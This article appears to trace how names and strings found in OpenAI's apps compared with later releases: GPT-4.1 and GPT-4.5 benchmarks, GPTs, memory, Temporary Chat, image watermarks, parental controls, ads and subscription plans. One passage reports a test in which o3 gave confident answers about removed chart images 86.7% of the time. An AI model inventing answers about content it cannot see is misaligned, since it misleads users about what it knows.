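A name in OpenAI's software usually shows that a model exists and which product line it belongs to. Text around the name may identify the first users, as the GPT-4.5 notification did. It is much harder to judge from a name how good the model is, even in comparison with its relatives. OpenAI published these scores when it launched GPT-4.1:

| Test | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
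|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 49.6% | 48.1% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 65.0% | 66.3% | 69.5% | 77.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | 23.6% | 54.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4.1 on the science questions but much lower on mathematics and programming. GPT-4.1 mini scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on mathematics but much lower on programming. Someone who knew only the names would probably have ranked GPT-4.5 first, GPT-4.1 second and GPT-4.1 mini third.

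Names are also a poor guide to price. OpenAI charged developers $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they sent to GPT-4.1 and $8 per million that it generated. GPT-4.1 nano cost one-twentieth as much, but the word "nano" suggests only that the model is cheaper, not by how much. With some newer models, the cost of an answer also depends on the effort setting, so even the full name isn't enough to predict it. When Willison had GPT-6.1 Sol draw a bird, the picture cost 3.66 cents at the "High" setting and 13.48 cents at "Max".

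Price also affected how long developers could use GPT-4.5. The model, which the notification had described as OpenAI's "largest", was expensive to run because of its size. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it said the new model matched or beat GPT-4.5 on many important abilities at a much lower cost. It gave developers three months to stop using GPT-4.5 and said it would end their access on July 14, 2025, less than five months after GPT-4.5's launch.

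A model's name doesn't include safety results. The Operator tables were unusual among Blaho's finds because they contained test scores. The GPT-5 trace came from a biosecurity test, so it showed that someone was testing the model for that kind of risk, but not the results. At the launch, OpenAI said it would treat GPT-5 thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which meant adding stronger safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution. OpenAI and its partners had spent 5,000 hours trying to get the model to misbehave.

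Some test results take even longer to appear. In August 2025, almost four months after Blaho found o3's name in the web app, OpenAI reported a test in which it removed the images from a set of questions about charts. o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

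## Interface features, subscription plans and advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI usually announces a new model on a single day, but it often releases ChatGPT interface features in stages and sometimes changes the interface without an announcement. The lead times below therefore end on the day OpenAI first gave a feature to ordinary users, even if most people got it later.

### Gizmo and GPTs

On November 5, 2023, the day before OpenAI's first developer conference, Blaho posted a video of a ChatGPT prototype called "Gizmo V8". The video showed a tool for making a customized version of the chatbot. He wrote that the tool had been renamed from "Magic Maker" to "GPT Builder", that the welcome message seemed to be gone, and that it could now generate profile pictures. BGR's *ChatGPT's Next Big Feature Might Let You Make Your Own GPT-4 Chatbot* (2023) reproduces the post.

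The video and a longer description on LinkedIn covered most of what the tool did. The user gave the bot a name, a description and instructions, and could add files for it to consult. The bot could browse the web, generate images with DALL-E and interpret code. One ready-made suggestion was "make a software engineer who helps format my code".

The X user CHOI had already posted some of this on November 2, in a list of rumors that included a "Gizmo announcement", a "Knowledge" feature and custom actions, which would give a bot additional functions. Blaho's post corroborated the list and showed the tool working.

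OpenAI announced the product as GPTs on November 6, one day after Blaho's post. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPTs* (2023), a GPT combines instructions, extra knowledge and skills such as searching the web, making images and analyzing data. All of these matched the prototype, and the release also included custom actions, which connect a GPT to outside services. OpenAI did not keep the names Gizmo and Magic Maker. The announcement uses the word "builder", but for a person who makes a GPT.

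BGR had noticed that the prototype's knowledge ran to April 2023 and treated this as good news for custom bots. OpenAI gave the same update to ChatGPT Plus in general. BGR was right that free users would have to wait for GPTs, which OpenAI opened first to Plus and Enterprise customers. In its account of the leaks, BGR did not mention the GPT Store, where people would be able to find one another's GPTs, or OpenAI's plan to pay the makers of popular ones.

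OpenAI said the store would open later in November. It then postponed the opening to 2024 because of the turmoil over Sam Altman's dismissal and reinstatement, according to The Decoder's *"Project Sunshine" takes ChatGPT personalization to the next level*. The article also reports that Blaho had found signs of a search function for the store and a place to display the best GPTs. OpenAI had promised both in its November announcement, so the find showed only that work on the store was continuing.

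### Memory and Temporary Chat

In mid-November 2023, an X user called Jush found options for a memory feature in ChatGPT's settings. In December, Blaho added supporting evidence from the page's source code, where the functions had the codename "Sunshine", and he called the whole thing "Project Sunshine". He also posted a video of a temporary chat option in the model menu, which he appears to have discovered himself.

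According to the text in the settings, memory would let ChatGPT learn between chats, making its answers more relevant. ChatGPT would become more helpful over time as it picked up details and preferences. Users could change what it remembered by sending a message, such as "Always write in Python" or "Forget everything about my last project". They could also turn memory off.

OpenAI announced both features on February 13, 2024, about two months after Blaho's evidence and three months after Jush's. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) describes controls much like those in the 2023 text. Users could tell ChatGPT to remember or forget something, and could switch memory off under "Personalization" in the settings. OpenAI also added a screen for viewing and deleting individual memories, which The Decoder's description of the earlier text doesn't mention. The screen mattered for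 privacy because deleting a chat did not delete the memories ChatGPT had formed from it.

OpenAI took longer to fully release learning between chats. The first version, in 2024, kept specific facts that the user had asked ChatGPT to remember or that it had picked up itself, which OpenAI later called "saved memories". On April 10, 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, starting with Plus and Pro subscribers. The Decoder had expected in 2023 that ChatGPT could learn from a user's existing chats, which fits the 2025 version better than the 2024 one.

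The first release was also small. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg News it would give memory to hundreds of thousands of free and paid users and review their feedback before expanding access. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users at the time, so fewer than one in a hundred got the feature. By September 5, 2024, OpenAI had extended it to the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans. In response to the test, it had also added a notice that appeared whenever ChatGPT updated its memories.

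Temporary Chat changed less between the trace and the release. In both, ChatGPT kept the conversation out of the user's history, did not carry information from other chats, and did not use the conversation for training. The Decoder thought the option would suit teams sharing one account, whereas OpenAI presented it as a way to talk without memory. OpenAI promoted it again on April 30, 2024, in a post that Android Authority (2024) reproduced.

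Temporary Chat has since changed. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, it can now use existing memories and custom instructions unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before sending the first message. Users can also save a temporary chat as a regular one.

### The message box

In late February 2025, around the time of the GPT-4.5 notification, Blaho found an experiment in the ChatGPT web app that rearranged the tools around the message box. dev.ua's *OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 model is approaching release* reported that OpenAI planned to move deep research, canvas (a separate space for writing and coding) and image features into the menu for choosing files. Techzine described this as part of a redesign to make switching between models and functions easier.

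OpenAI did move the tools, though to a different place, starting with the mobile apps. On May 6, 2025, about ten weeks after Blaho's find, it announced in its release notes that it had replaced the row of tool icons with a single button that opened a menu. It had removed no tools and wanted only to clear space on the screen.

The web app followed on May 21, about twelve weeks after the find, without an announcement. BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Makeover* (2025) shows the message box before and after the change. Image generation, web search, canvas and deep research had moved into a new "Tools" menu beside the + button, which still handled files and cloud storage connections. OpenAI had therefore grouped the tools, as in the experiment, but kept them separate from the files.

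Blaho also found new text for deep research. When the tool was on, the message box displayed an offer to research in the background and a request for relevant sources, areas of focus and files. It is unclear whether that wording reached the public. In the May version, BGR found a deep research menu where users could connect apps such as GitHub and turn web search on or off.

### Watermarks on images

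On April 2, 2025, shortly after OpenAI introduced image generation with GPT-4o, Blaho posted that the resulting images "might soon include a watermark". He had found two strings in the web app, the option "Save image without watermark" and "watermarked asset pointer". The second suggests that ChatGPT would keep a marked copy of an image as well as a clean one. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI may be trialling watermarks on its AI images* (2025) reported the post.

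Days later, he found another reference to the watermark in the Android app, "image-gen-watermark-for-free". This looks like the name of a feature flag, and Blaho thought the watermark would most likely apply only to free users. Cyber Daily's headline overstated the evidence by describing a trial. The strings showed that OpenAI was preparing a watermark, but not that any users were receiving marked images.

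Work on the watermark was still going on in July. Android Authority's *ChatGPT may soon watermark your AI-generated images* (2025) describes how the site activated a "Save without watermark" option in version 1.2025.196 of the Android beta. The option appeared on a free account, which is odd if OpenAI meant to sell unmarked images to subscribers. Android Authority suggested that the feature might be unfinished. OpenAI might instead have planned to let everyone remove the watermark but put the option in a menu where casual users would rarely look.

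OpenAI does not appear to have ever released an automatic visible watermark for ChatGPT images. Its current help page about the origin of generated content tells people who want a visible mark to ask for one in the prompt, for example with "Include a visible OpenAI watermark in the image". Free users would not need that advice if ChatGPT marked their images automatically. The page describes only current practice, so OpenAI could still have run a small test in 2025.

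OpenAI adopted an invisible watermark on May 19, 2026, 412 days after Blaho's first post. The watermark uses *SynthID*, a Google DeepMind technique that changes the image itself in a way software can detect. Since 2024, OpenAI had attached metadata about an image's origin to the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that a screenshot or a change of format can remove this metadata, and that the watermark is more likely to survive.

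SynthID is a different feature from the one that Blaho found, rather than a delayed release of it. OpenAI applies SynthID to supported images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer platform, and its help page doesn't mention a difference between free and paid plans or a menu option to save a copy without the watermark. SynthID also has a different purpose, which is to let anyone check an image with OpenAI's verification tool, whereas a visible mark that subscribers could avoid would have given people a reason to pay.

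### Parental controls and video

On September 28, 2025, Blaho posted a recap that listed strings about video in Sora and ChatGPT, parental controls and some hidden tools. The recap may repeat findings that he or others published earlier, so the intervals given here between publication and release are minimums.

OpenAI released parental controls the next day, on the web first. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, turn off voice mode, memory or image generation, and keep the teenager's conversations out of model training. Parents can't read those conversations, but OpenAI may notify them when its system and trained reviewers find signs of a serious safety risk.

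The Sora app came out on September 30, two days after the recap. O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*, described it as an attempt to win viewers from TikTok, YouTube and other sources of short videos. The strings about Sora plausibly refer to this app, but they could also refer to an older Sora page for sharing images and videos, which OpenAI's terms of service already mentioned in April 2025.

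It is also unclear what became of the strings about video in ChatGPT. A label for a video function could have been for a generator inside ChatGPT, a link to Sora or an experiment that OpenAI dropped. The hidden tools are even harder to trace, because no known source connects them with a product that OpenAI later announced.

### Advertising

Blaho posted the advertising strings on the last weekend of November 2025. Android Central's *ChatGPT for Android is about to be low-key flooded with ads* reported that the Android beta contained names such as "AdTarget" and "ApiAdTarget", besides the four phrases that most of the press quoted. These names suggest that OpenAI was building a way to choose ads for particular users or conversations, but they do not show what it would base the choice on.

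Blaho also guessed that the ads would be product cards, like those in an online marketplace, and would appear in certain conversations but not "inside every normal chat", according to Hello Partner's *OpenAI Experiments with Marketplace Ads in ChatGPT*. In *OpenAI plants testing ads in ChatGPT Android app*, TestingCatalog likewise expected ads mainly in searches, shopping and recommendations.

A day after Blaho's post, the X user Yuchen Jin shared a screenshot of what he took to be an ad. It showed, below ChatGPT's answer, a picture of a water bottle with the words "Find a fitness class" and an invitation to connect Peloton, the fitness company. Android Authority called it possibly the first evidence of ads in use. But OpenAI says it began testing ads more than two months later, so the Peloton message was probably something else, such as a suggestion to link an outside app to ChatGPT.

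OpenAI began the test in the United States on February 9, 2026, 71 or 72 days after Blaho's post. The Thai edition of its announcement, *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT* (2026), limits the ads to logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. Free users could opt out of the ads by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI had published its advertising principles before the test, so Blaho's lead over the company's first public statement on its advertising plans was shorter.

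Blaho's guess about the form of the ads was good. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for help with a potluck dinner, and a separate box under the answer shows an enchilada kit from a grocery company, with the price and cooking time. OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. It kept ads out of chats about sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

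Other details in the code have no clear match. The announcement does not mention "bazaar content", and its example shows one ad rather than a carousel of several. OpenAI also did not restrict ads to searches, as the phrase "search ad" might have suggested. It may have used these terms internally or saved the formats for later, since it said it would add more over time. In March 2026, it announced that it would extend the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in May it announced plans for five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan.

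### How the cases compare

The table uses the earliest dated trace, even when someone other than Blaho found it. "Late" means later than a date OpenAI had set, so the term doesn't apply to most features, which had no promised date.

| Feature | Earliest dated trace | First release | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTs | November 2, 2023 (CHOI) | November 6, 2023 | Shipped as shown, under a new name |
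| Temporary Chat | December 2023 | February 13, 2024 | Shipped as shown |
| Memory | Mid-November 2023 (Jush) | February 13, 2024 | Shipped changed |
| Regrouped tools | Late February 2025 | May 6, 2025 | Shipped changed |
| Ads | November 29 or 30, 2025 | February 9, 2026 | Shipped changed |
| GPT Store | November 6, 2023 (OpenAI's own announcement) | Postponed to 2024 | Shipped late |
| Parental controls | By September 28, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | Shipped, with too little detail to compare |
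| Visible image watermark | April 2, 2025 | None known | No sign of release |
| Video in ChatGPT, hidden tools | By September 28, 2025 | Unclear | Unresolved |

### Plans, checkout and dots

The best-documented early evidence of a subscription plan came from CHOI. The November 2023 list described a Team plan at $30 per person per month for a minimum of three people, and screenshots indicated OpenAI would not train its models on customers' data. By February 2024, OpenAI described ChatGPT Team as an existing plan and promised not to train on content from it.

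Any post by Blaho about later plans or services would need a date before it could be compared with OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI introduced the Go plan on August 18, 2025, at first only in India, for 399 rupees a month. It introduced Instant Checkout, which lets people buy products without leaving a chat, on September 29, 2025, starting with American users and Etsy sellers.

Exactly a year later, OpenAI launched Pro 500, a $500-a-month plan with access to a faster version of GPT-6 Astra. On the same day, it introduced dots, agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working on a user's goals between conversations. Eligible Pro and Business Premium users got dots first, but Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not use them at launch.
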